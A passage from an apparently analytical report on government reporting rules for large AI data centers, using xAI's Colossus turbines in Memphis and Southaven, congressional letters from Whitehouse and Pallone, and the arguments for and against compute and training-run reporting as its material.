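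| Rule | Status | Would it show where a cluster is? | Would it show the size? | Would it show when a run starts? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA's data center survey | Proposed for 2027 | To EIA | Yearly energy use, to EIA | No | Combined totals |
| Utility reports to EIA | Law since 3 December 2026 | Only the utility's area | Yearly grid sales to all its data centers | No | Probably totals for each utility |
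| California's AI law | In force | No | No | No | Safety procedures and model reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No | No | No | Safety documents |
| EU notification | In force | No | No | Approximately, to the Commission | A list of models |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Bill | Yes | Energy use | No | Most of what operators report |

### What two senior legislators had to ask

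Members of Congress were not much better informed than newspaper readers. On 15 April 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked EPA about the Southaven turbines in a letter posted on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), where he is the senior Democrat. His footnotes mostly cite SELC's web pages, local television stations and newspapers. He relied on an SELC article for the number of turbines and on the press report about Floodlight's drone flight for evidence that they were running.

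Whitehouse also cited a little-noticed planning document, a March 2025 protocol by Trinity Consultants for modeling the air pollution from a new gas plant for CTC at Tulane Road. SELC had put a copy online. xAI's affiliate was therefore preparing to generate power for the second site in the same month it bought the land, ten months before Mississippi released a draft permit.

Mistakes in the letter suggest that Whitehouse's information was indirect. He dated the NAACP's lawsuit to January, although it had begun the day before he wrote, and attributed Shelby County's turbine permit to the state of Tennessee. He had to ask EPA what it had known about xAI's plans, and he requested its communications with the company and both states' regulators. The accompanying press release, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*,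 called this the start of an investigation. Whitehouse also asked whether EPA would enforce the permit rules, two months before the Justice Department took xAI's side in court.

Representative Frank Pallone had better evidence when he wrote to Musk on 28 July, because the lawsuit had by then produced exhibits. He called the court cases "some of the only transparency" into the company's operations (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026). He counted at least 60 turbines in Southaven from the exhibits, and MDEQ listed 69 two days later.

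Pallone's staff also questioned xAI in person in early June. He wrote that the company's representatives were by far the worst prepared his staff had met from any company. The representatives indicated that work on the stalled water recycling plant would resume in August, but two weeks later the date had slipped to as late as March 2027.

Pallone sent ten written requests, with answers due on 11 August. He wanted the model, age and operating dates of every turbine used since January 2024, the plans for more through 2028, and any analysis of the sites' projected or actual power consumption. He did not ask how many chips xAI had or what it was training, but one request might have covered that anyway. In it, he asked for all of xAI's communications about Colossus with a list of agencies that included Commerce. Read literally, that would include any report the company had made under Biden's order,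 though Pallone was presumably thinking of permits.

Both men belonged to the minority party, so neither could issue a subpoena without support from the Republicans who ran their committees.

### The arguments over reporting duties

Cost is the weakest objection to a reporting requirement like the one in the 2023 order. BIS estimated that compliance would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. At $94.94 an hour, the rate EIA uses for its own survey, that is about $475,000 a year, while Colossus 1 alone cost billions. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the expense would not have influenced anyone's decision to build.

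Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, but mainly for information about training. A rival that learned of a planned run six months ahead could change its own release dates. It would gain much less from learning the address and approximate power of a building that anyone can photograph from the air. Now that SpaceX rents out chips, a report could also expose its customers' plans. Under the order's wording, SpaceX, as the owner, would have reported Colossus 1, and Anthropic would have reported any large training run it conducted there.

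Another serious objection is that a single government file listing the country's largest clusters, their next training runs and the protections around their models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Keeping the file small and leaving out details that officials do not need would reduce the risk.

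Another objection is that a law written to secure military supplies is a poor legal basis for supervising commercial software. BIS answered in its draft that defense manufacturers increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know who can build it and how reliable it is. That is a fair reason for occasional surveys of the industry, but less obviously one for permanent quarterly reports, which Congress could authorize directly. The authority to collect energy data is clearer. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pointed out in a letter published by Warren's office that a 1974 law already lets EIA demand figures from facilities that use a great deal of energy.

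Fixed thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. By Epoch AI's late November figures, Colossus 2 alone has about 15 times the computing power of the order's threshold, even counted at 16 bits. About 40,000 GB200s would now be enough to reach it. Biden's order required Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date for this reason, but an agency will collect many routine reports if it raises them too slowly and miss clusters if it raises them too fast.

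The argument for requiring companies to report is strongest for training runs, because outsiders could eventually find and measure the buildings but could not tell when the runs took place. Without meters inside the building, a government can reliably learn of a run before it ends only from the company. But Memphis residents and other governments would not see a confidential report, so it cannot replace public records of power and pollution.

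Officials would also need a way to check what a company told them. Pallone quoted emails in which xAI's consultant told MDEQ on 6 September 2025 that the overall plan was for 17 turbines in Southaven, when 18 had been on the site since August. An inspector could correct an error like that by counting turbines from the road or the air, but would have to see the company's computer logs to check a report about a training run.
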